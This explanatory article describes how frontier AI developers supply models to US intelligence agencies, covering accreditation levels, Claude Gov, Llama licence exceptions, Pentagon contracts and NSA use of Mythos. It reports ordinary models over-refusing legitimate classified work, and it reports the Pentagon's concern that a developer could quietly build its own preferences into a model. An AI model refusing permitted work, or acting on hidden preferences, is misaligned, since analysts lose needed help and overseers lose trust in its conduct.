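# How frontier AI companies offer their models to the CIA and other US intelligence agencies

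## How a commercial AI model reaches an intelligence agency

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, several of them have offered their models to the US intelligence community, the 18 government organisations that collect and analyse information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can summarise, translate, answer questions and write code. These abilities appeal to agencies that receive more reports than their staff can read.

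Ordinary customers use a commercial AI model over the internet, sending each request to computers that the developer runs or rents. Intelligence agencies can't send secret documents that way, so a copy of the model has to be installed on a network that the government has cut off from the internet. Installing it there requires the developer, a cloud company, a government security official and usually a software contractor.

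### The CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon

*Members of the IC*, the official list from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes 18 organisations. The CIA and ODNI, which oversees the others, are independent agencies. Nine more, including the NSA, are part of the Defense Department, and seven belong to other departments. The CIA recruits human sources abroad, runs covert operations on the president's orders, and writes analysis for senior officials using intelligence from the whole community. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified systems from similar spying.

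Most of the public contracts and disputes involve the Pentagon, but the CIA signs its own contracts, so Pentagon awards and bans do not automatically apply to it. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that nothing in section 3252, the statute he cited, lets the secretary stop a company from supplying other agencies.

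The CIA's independence protects it from the defense secretary's purchasing decisions but from very little else. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The directive covered the CIA, although the same court held it unlawful that August. Hegseth also invoked a second statute, section 4713. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a designation under that law could trigger a joint review by several agencies that ends in removal across the whole government.

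### Secret, Top Secret and Impact Level 6

Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, information is Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Many Top Secret documents also belong to compartments, which only people on a particular list may open. Each level has its own networks. The military's main Secret network is SIPRNet, and the intelligence community's main Top Secret network is JWICS.

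AI companies' announcements often mention Impact Level 6 (IL6), a term from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's security rules for cloud computing. In DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6, the highest, covers classified information up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the level requires dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work, in a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet. Microsoft staffs its IL6 service with US citizens who hold security clearances.

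Analysts therefore can't use a model at IL6 for Top Secret work. They can bring a Secret report up to a Top Secret network through controlled transfer points, but can't send a Top Secret report down to a model on SIPRNet. To use the model on the Top Secret network, the agency needs a second copy on other machines and a second approval from other officials. DISA calls its levels "a DOD construct only" and refers customers with more sensitive data to cloud services that the intelligence community approves for itself. The CIA publishes no breakdown of its work by network, but most of its analysis is generally understood to happen at Top Secret. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services teamed up to offer the Claude models to intelligence and defense agencies. The system described in Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* had an IL6 rating, which on its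 own would not have got Claude onto a Top Secret network.

### From the developer to the analyst

The process begins with training, when the developer decides what the model learns and which requests it tends to decline. These tendencies are part of the finished model, so they remain wherever it is deployed. Anthropic trains separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, partly because ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material. The developer also writes a usage policy that sets rules for what customers may do, but this policy binds them only by contract and is not built into the model.

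A cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon then installs a copy on its isolated servers. The provider controls the machines, and some of its cleared staff may have access to the data on them. How much they can read depends on the contract and on technical controls that outsiders mostly can't inspect. Microsoft promised in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), a post for government customers, that prompts (the requests users type) and the model's answers would stay inside its Top Secret cloud, where OpenAI couldn't access them.

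The next step is accreditation, the official decision that a system may handle information of a given classification. The Pentagon does this in two steps. DISA first examines the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation, which covers only that service and can be revoked by DISA. An official on the customer's side then reviews the particular use, accepts any remaining risk, and signs an authorisation to operate. For Top Secret systems, the intelligence community has its own rules, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 503. In both cases, the accrediting official assesses security, not the quality of the model's analysis.

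The integrator, a contractor such as Palantir, builds the model into software that analysts already use. DISA requires a finished application like this to get its own approval, even when it runs on an already approved cloud service. The integrator's software selects the documents the model receives, sets the wording of the accompanying instructions, and determines how much of the result appears on screen.

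The agency ultimately decides who gets an account and which databases the software may search, and it can keep records of every request. It can also test a model before letting anyone rely on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

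Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The copy does not change on its own, and the only way to update it is to train a replacement and test that again. Claude Gov includes a monitoring component that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the component can't block anything.

Most of this account rests on sworn statements from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing to have no control over its models after delivery. The account is credible because the government did not dispute it, even while arguing in court that Anthropic was dangerous. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had warned in March 2026 that the company might disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. By August the government's lawyers had backed away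 from the idea that Anthropic had hidden access, but they kept a narrower concern that it could quietly build its own preferences into a model before delivering it. This concern is harder to dismiss because the developer does control the model before delivery, and its seriousness depends on how much one trusts the government's testing. The court was describing Pentagon systems. The CIA's arrangements are not public and could differ in detail, though a closed network should keep a developer from seeing inside it in much the same way at any agency.

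### An invented example: 500 reports

Suppose a CIA analyst is tracking a shipping company and wants a summary of 500 Russian-language reports. This example and its numbers are made up.

The analyst logs in on a Top Secret network. The agency's access system checks the analyst's account and clearance, and can deny access before the analyst reaches any AI model. It logs the attempt whether or not it grants access.

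The integrator's software then collects the reports, leaving out twelve that belong to a compartment the analyst can't access. If the screen doesn't show that only 488 of the 500 reports were included, the analyst will believe the summary covers all of them. At about 800 words each, the remaining reports total about 390,000 words, which is too much for this model to read at once. The software splits them into ten batches, has the model summarize each one, and then has it merge the ten summaries. The analyst's single request therefore becomes eleven requests to the model, and any detail left out of a batch summary can't appear in the merged version.

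The requests go to the cloud provider's servers on the same closed network. With a model like Claude Gov, the monitoring component would give each request a risk score and let it through.

The model's training might lead it to refuse a batch that includes, for example, reports on smuggled explosives with some chemistry in them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem with its partners and the government after learning of it. In the explosives example, Anthropic would have no way of noticing the refusal. Someone at the agency or the integrator would have to report it, and then either the integrator would reword the instructions or the developer would train a different model.

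The analyst who receives a summary from the model has to check it against the original reports. Accreditation established that the system could hold the reports safely, and testing gave some idea of how the model usually performs, but neither shows whether a particular summary is accurate. If the summary covers about 500 reports, an analyst who reads 20 of them at random has about a 4% chance of opening any given report that the model got wrong. Good software would link each sentence of the summary to its source so that analysts could check it faster, though they could still skip the check.

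If the request had broken the developer's usage policy, for instance because the 500 reports were about Americans and the task was part of a mass surveillance programme, the agency's own auditors could find the violation in the logs. The developer would learn of it only if someone with access told the company.

### Offered, accredited, used

Press reports tend to confuse three claims. A model is *offered* when a company makes it available to government customers, and the company's own announcement is enough to establish that. It is *accredited* when an official has approved a specific system for a specific level of classification. It is *used* when an agency's staff do actual work with it. Evidence of use has to come from a source closer to the agency, such as a named official, a court record or a well-sourced leak. People in the industry use "deployed" for any of the three.

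On 7 May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into a Top Secret cloud with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the work had taken 18 months and that the service had gone live the previous Thursday. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told her that it was "deployed" and "answering questions". The model was static, meaning it could read files without learning from them, and about 10,000 people would in theory be able to access it.

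The same article says that the service still had to go through testing and accreditation by the intelligence community, and the 10,000 were potential users, so it does not show that American spies had started working with GPT-4. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Chappell declined to predict a date for accreditation because the government controlled the process. Two weeks later, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) said more carefully that Microsoft "was offering" GPT-4 for top-secret networks.

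Approval took a little over eight months. On 16 January 2025 Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, had been authorised for Top Secret work under Directive 503. Microsoft now named the model as GPT-4o, a successor to the one in the original announcement. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reported that the 2024 installation had been for testing, and that only the new authorisation made wider use possible.

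Approval for Secret data came after approval for Top Secret data. DISA authorised the same service at IL6 in early February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The lower level did not have to be approved first because these were separate decisions about separate clouds.

Neither authorisation shows whether intelligence officers then used the service. Microsoft wrote in the same post that US intelligence organisations were already using AI, but did not connect any of them to this product. It named one early adopter, Palantir, on both the Secret and the Top Secret cloud.

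## What Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and their rivals offered

An intelligence agency can get a commercial model in three forms. It can take the standard model that businesses use, running inside a contractor's software. It can take a custom model that the developer has trained for government work. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it without the developer's help. American companies had offered all three by June 2025. The form largely determines how much say the developer has once the model is running.

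### Claude inside Palantir's software

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models through Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects language models to a customer's data. The platform ran on Amazon Web Services in Palantir's IL6 environment, which could handle data classified no higher than Secret. The models had become available there earlier that month.

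Selling to the government means mastering complicated contracting rules, and Axios noted that companies that had already done so had a head start. Anthropic could have approached the agencies alone, but Palantir had the customers and the accredited environment.

The companies said Claude could process large amounts of complex data quickly, spot patterns and trends, speed up the review and preparation of documents, and help officials make urgent decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". These tasks are not specific to intelligence work. The announcement's only worked example was an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on Claude and Palantir's platform to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. The announcement therefore shows that Claude was offered in an accredited environment, but not that it had been used for intelligence work. The Information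 later reported that Palantir's customers had used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. That is evidence of use, but "customers" could equally mean an Army command or the CIA.

Anthropic controlled this version through the training it had already done and its usage policy. Agencies got the standard model, including its usual refusals.

### Claude Gov and the argument over refusals

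Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced custom models that, according to the company, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed. Only people working in classified environments could get access. Anthropic did not name the agencies or the classification level.

Anthropic said that, compared with ordinary Claude, Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified material, understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interprets complex cybersecurity data better. It also said that the models had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

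Ordinary models refuse legitimate intelligence work because developers train them for the public. Developers reward a model for declining certain kinds of request, and it learns to pick up on features that tend to go with harm. It can't check who is asking. A document stamped Secret may look like a leak. A report on a bomb-maker's methods contains much of the same text as a request for bomb-making instructions, and a file on a foreign officer's daily movements could pass for a stalker's notes. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it for help prioritising drone strike targets (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

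Some mistaken refusals are acceptable in a public chatbot if they help turn away people who mean harm. They are harder to justify on a network where every user holds a clearance and reading about bombs is part of the job.

The worry is that some of those refusals were useful. On a closed network, a refusal is the developer's only limit that applies at the moment of a request. If an official asks for help with something unlawful, a human colleague might object, but a model trained to refuse less is less likely to. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She was talking about a document on OpenAI's models, but the concern applies to any custom model of this kind.

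There is a decent case for what Anthropic says it offers, which is a model, Claude Gov, that refuses less with classified information, not one that does whatever anyone asks. Refusing to summarise a Secret report protects nobody if the analyst can already read it. A language model is also badly placed to judge whether an operation has legal authority, because it is given a few pages of text and none of the supporting paperwork. Agency lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees are supposed to make that judgement.

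The strength of the reply depends on which refusals Anthropic removed, and the company has said little about that. Claude Gov could have undergone "the same safety testing" without getting the same scores, since a model built to refuse less might well score differently on a test that counts refusals. Anthropic's announcement included no figures. The case for fewer refusals seems strong for translation and summaries. It is weaker for tasks such as compiling files on individuals, where a refusal might make somebody stop and think, even if an integrator could often get round it by rewording the instructions.

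### Llama and the ban on espionage

Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models, so anyone who accepts the licence and its conditions can download them. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits dangerous uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On its face, that rules out most of what the CIA and the NSA would want a model for.

In November 2024, Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defense and national security and the contractors supporting them. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to them and named fourteen partners, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, which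 prepares data and models for other organisations, was adapting it for work such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg suggested that language models could also help track terrorist financing.

The post did not mention the ban, although the Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to it. Meta did not write the exception into its rules either. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for the next generation of models, again prohibits military use and espionage and does not mention the US government. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies whose plans fall under a prohibition should email the company, which considers requests case by case. An agency's permission to use Llama for intelligence work therefore depends on Meta's public statements and any private agreements with the company.

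In practice, an agency may not have needed permission, because the model files were on the internet. The exception probably mattered more to the contractors, which would hesitate to take the legal and reputational risk of building a product on a model whose licence forbids the product's purpose.

Meta has the least power of all the developers to enforce its terms. Once somebody has downloaded Llama, Meta can't see what goes into the model or what comes out. Anthropic can't see into a closed network either, but it decides what the next Claude Gov will refuse and whether to supply it. An agency with a copy of Llama can keep it forever. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on data the agency chooses), which can remove refusals. Meta could complain that an agency had broken the licence, but only if it found out what the agency was doing.

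The ban had not stopped Chinese researchers from using Llama for military work. Days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that a group including people with ties to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. According to GZERO Media, the researchers expected it to be used for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. Their work came to light because they published a paper on it. Outsiders can see little of how policies are enforced even at companies that run their own models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforce their policies.

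The developer's lack of control is also the selling point. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that governments could run Llama without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on their own secret data, and host it "at various levels of classification" (Kaplan, 2025). He was describing what a government could do with Llama, which has no classification level of its own. Kaplan also wrote that Llama had helped develop tools for the US military and national security agencies, but the one project he described was an Army pilot to speed up routine repairs.

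Meta extended the offer to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in late 2024, and to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union in September 2025. The same month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, announced an arrangement for every federal department to use Llama, which it said would spare agencies from negotiating individually (GSA, 2025).

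Llama is no longer Meta's main line of models. In August 2026, the company's developer site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4, alongside a newer family called Muse. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reported that Meta had spent the previous year mixing open and proprietary releases before recommitting to open weights that month with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't ban military use or espionage, so agencies don't need an exception to use it. In October, Meta released a far larger open model, Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta is keeping its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with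 open weight model Muse Spark Open*), so an agency that relies on Meta's downloads gets independence from the company but can't use its best model.

### ChatGPT Gov and OpenAI for Government

OpenAI's models reached classified networks through Microsoft's cloud. In 2025, OpenAI also launched separate products under its own name, which are easy to confuse with the Microsoft versions because their names are similar.

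OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) came out on 28 January, twelve days after Microsoft's Top Secret authorisation. ChatGPT Gov gave agencies the usual chat interface, running GPT-4o, with controls for administrators. Each agency could install it in its own section of Microsoft's commercial or government cloud, which OpenAI said would make it easier to meet security requirements such as Impact Level 5, which excludes classified data. The company was still "evaluating" an expansion to Microsoft's classified clouds, so at launch an intelligence officer might have had GPT-4o on a Top Secret network through Microsoft's service, but not ChatGPT Gov.

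OpenAI also reported that since 2024, more than 90,000 people at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent ChatGPT more than 18 million messages. Its examples included the Air Force Research Laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Minnesota's translation office, but no intelligence agency.

In June 2025 OpenAI gathered its government work into a programme called OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025). The programme included ChatGPT Gov, practical support, previews of coming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. OpenAI didn't describe the custom models or name a classification level for them.

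Both announcements made government customers subject to OpenAI's usage policies. The June announcement also disclosed a pilot with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI presented the pilot as mostly administrative, listing better access to health care for service members, easier handling of purchasing data, and cyber defense. The Pentagon, however, said it was paying for prototypes to address national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", The Washington Times reported.

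### What the Pentagon contracts contain

The pilot was one of four agreements. Anthropic, Google and xAI got the other three in July 2025, each with the same $200 million ceiling. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be much lower.

Little more was public until The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) on 8 September 2026. The outlet had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. In them, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible applications ranged from logistics to military intelligence.

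The companies were selling advice as well as software, and all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the developers test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The developers would brief officials on their models' current and likely future capabilities, comment on the department's AI strategy, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI. One stated aim was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

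The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf objected that this lets companies judge the dangers of products they are selling, and said independent assessment would serve the public better. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs know best what is coming. That is probably true, so the Pentagon would struggle to notice if a forecast left something out.

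OpenAI's agreement changed on 27 February 2026 to cover classified networks. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that the deal came hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers would work inside the military to help staff install and use the system, and could go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. OpenAI would therefore have people near the model, unlike a company that only ships software to a closed network. A section headed "System Oversight" is completely blacked out. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified-network agreements, so this is weak evidence that their agreements lack one.

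### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's companion report covered a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The released text doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing.

OpenAI said that it had never agreed to this. It said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract had left it out. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, records the company's agreement to an expanded P00003. The government's lawyer in the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew that confirmation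 within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct document, but gave no date.

A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, but it could have appeared in one that has since been replaced. The 27 February version has the same heading on mission models, with all the text beneath it redacted. OpenAI's denial may well be accurate, and mixing up drafts is a common mistake. Releasing the signed page would settle the question. OpenAI has already conceded in its own account that the Pentagon asked.

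Other developers have partly met such requests. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from the models they supplied to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, while OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the same guardrails. OpenAI's models could therefore still refuse requests from military users on that portal, regardless of what the company agreed to for classified networks.

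All of these are military contracts, and they don't show that the CIA bought anything. The Intercept's reports don't identify the agency as a customer. The NSA and some other intelligence agencies are part of the Defense Department, but a contract to build prototypes for the department doesn't prove that any of them uses the results.

### The May 2026 agreements

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a larger set of agreements to put AI on its classified networks. DW listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI in February) and Reflection (a start-up that makes open-weight models). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle. Meta was on neither list. The tools were for "lawful operational use", a phrase close to the one Anthropic had refused.

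The Pentagon left Anthropic out because of that dispute. Eighteen months earlier, Palantir had advertised itself as the first company to bring Claude into classified environments, and now the department was signing up rivals to replace Anthropic. The rivals' systems still needed accreditation. But parts of the NSA, a Pentagon agency, were using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's restricted models with strong hacking abilities, until the White House imposed limits in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

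## What is known about use at the CIA and the NSA

Named officials have confirmed that the CIA uses generative AI, but they haven't said which companies' models it uses. Most of the detail about particular models comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and most of that concerns the NSA.

Company statements give limited information about how the agencies use the models. A developer knows which customers it supplies but usually can't see what they do on a closed network, and it has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. The restriction of Claude Gov to classified environments, which Anthropic also described to The Washington Times (2025), shows where the models were but little else. When reporters asked in February 2026 about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a spokesperson quoted in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid* would not comment on whether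 Claude had been used in any specific operation.

### What CIA officials have said

Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI innovation, gave the most concrete list of uses at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington in June 2024. According to Washington Technology's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI*, she said that analysts across the US intelligence community were using generative AI in classified settings to search for material, get help with writing, brainstorm and come up with counterarguments. She also said that the CIA used it with open sources, meaning news and other public information, to help staff sort events and search the collection by asking ordinary questions.

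At the same conference, more than four months before the Palantir announcement, Amazon and Anthropic announced that intelligence agencies could get two Claude 3 models through Amazon's classified marketplace. The work on Raman's list may not have involved these models, since it was already under way and she didn't name a model. The CIA had other options too. A 2023 press report had said it was building its own language model.

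On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* called his remarks a rare public glimpse of the agency's work with AI. Politico's account, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), described the 300 projects as tests, with examples such as translation and processing large datasets. Some may have had nothing to do with spying, since *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) included back-office work among the CIA's opportunities for AI. A project can also fail its test or use a small translation program instead of a frontier model, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the CIA relies on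 companies like Anthropic or OpenAI.

Reporters described the AI-generated report differently. Government Executive wrote only that AI had generated it, while Politico called it "autonomous". Semafor made the strongest claim in its headline, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). None reported what the document was about, who received it, or whether an officer checked it before it went out.

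*The Silent Revolution* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), written by a member of the audience, called the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If that's right, the AI may have written up raw information from the field, which is a smaller step than interpreting it. But the article also said that automated agents were already sorting incoming data, which Government Executive reported as a plan, so this account deserves little weight.

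Most of what Ellis said about analysis was about the future. He said that within a couple of years, all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards (the profession's rules for sound analysis) and flag trends for analysts to examine. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

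CIA Director John Ratcliffe spoke at Amazon's 2026 conference in Washington on 30 June. The CIA's text of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), quotes him referring to "our widespread adoption of AI" and promising to give officers the best tools available. This is an official claim that the CIA uses AI, but he didn't name a model or describe a task that one performs.

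Ratcliffe was more specific about buying technology. He said that acquiring a new product for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, and the security assessment that followed took at least nine more. The CIA had since made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reported that the agency had cut the process from nearly three years to roughly six months, but the CIA's text describes six months as a goal for most acquisitions. The text does not make clear whether the six months include the security assessment, or how many of the nearly 400 acquisitions involved AI.

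### Does the CIA use Claude?

Raman, Ellis and Ratcliffe did not name any model in use at the CIA in these speeches. The most direct evidence is in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026), which quotes an unnamed administration official: "All the intel agencies use Anthropic."

The official appeared to know about the White House's talks with Anthropic, and the remark fits the company's statement that national security agencies had deployed Claude Gov. But it was a sweeping comment, made while explaining why every department except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's products, and the official's example was the Department of Energy protecting the power grid. Taken literally, "all the intel agencies" would include the nine that belong to the Pentagon. The official also didn't say what "use" meant, which could range from a trial by a few engineers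 to daily work by thousands of analysts.

The quotation makes it more likely than not that the CIA had some access to Claude in the spring of 2026. It doesn't show what the agency did with the model or whether it still has access. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, but the CIA makes its own arrangements, so the Pentagon's use doesn't answer these questions either.

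### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA case is better documented, although much of the evidence again comes from anonymous sources. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. About 40 organisations had access, and Anthropic named 12. On 19 April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources who said that the NSA was using the model, but Axios couldn't establish how. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2026).

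Later reporting by several news organisations supported the basic claim and added a reason for the NSA's interest. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's recent Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks.

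An agency that needs more chips has to install them inside its closed network, whereas a business can rent them from a public cloud. A model can therefore be on offer to an agency, and even accredited, when the agency has no chips to run it on. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to agreement by Congress. The claim that only Mythos would do suited officials who were trying to justify a contract with a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted, but it could still be true.

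In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Claude Mythos and support its use. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarised the report. If the report is right, Anthropic may know more about the NSA's work than about work on the Pentagon systems described in court, where it can't see the prompts.

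Accounts differ on how far the NSA went in using Mythos. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described offensive use as already happening. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) said the agency tried the model on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive operations, but that it was unclear whether the NSA was using it in live operations. Both articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate each other.

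Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Some people took the remark to mean that AI had become far more dangerous to computer networks than anyone had realised.

A US official then told the AP that one of Anthropic's models had indeed found weaknesses in classified systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The model found them during a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a network so that its owners can repair it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). DiMolfetta reported that, according to The Economist's defence editor,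 an official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

Finding a weakness is easier than breaking in, and testers who start with a login to the network have an advantage over outsiders. Public reports don't give the testers' initial access or the number of systems they tried. The NSA declined to comment. Mythos probably helped find flaws in classified networks, but the claim of "almost all" depends on one senator's account of a conversation.

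### The interruption in June

The NSA partly lost access to Mythos 5 that month because of an export-control order. The administration had told Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and a more limited version for general release, Fable 5. Anthropic said it disabled both models for all customers to comply.

The NSA began using Mythos after the Pentagon moved to cut the company off, and kept using it until the export order. The supply-chain designation was not the reason it stopped.

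DiMolfetta's sources said some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access. They also said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official cited by The Economist's editor said the agency's red teams were cut off too, because their permission to use the model came through Project Glasswing. Anthropic says it can't switch off a copy on the Pentagon's closed networks. If the same is true at the NSA, the affected staff had probably either been using a service that the company controlled or lost their authority to use a copy that still worked.

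The interruption was short for at least some customers. By 27 June, the government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos for selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). By late August, the administration had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

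That article also contains the latest detailed public account of the agency's use. Current and former officials had told The New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. They said it was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could spot weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

### Testing models and using them

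Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a developer's online service, installing a copy on a government network, or receiving a model for security tests.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. National security agencies are to design classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The order forbids making this a compulsory licensing scheme, and the White House told developers that the arrangement would not cover open-weight models.

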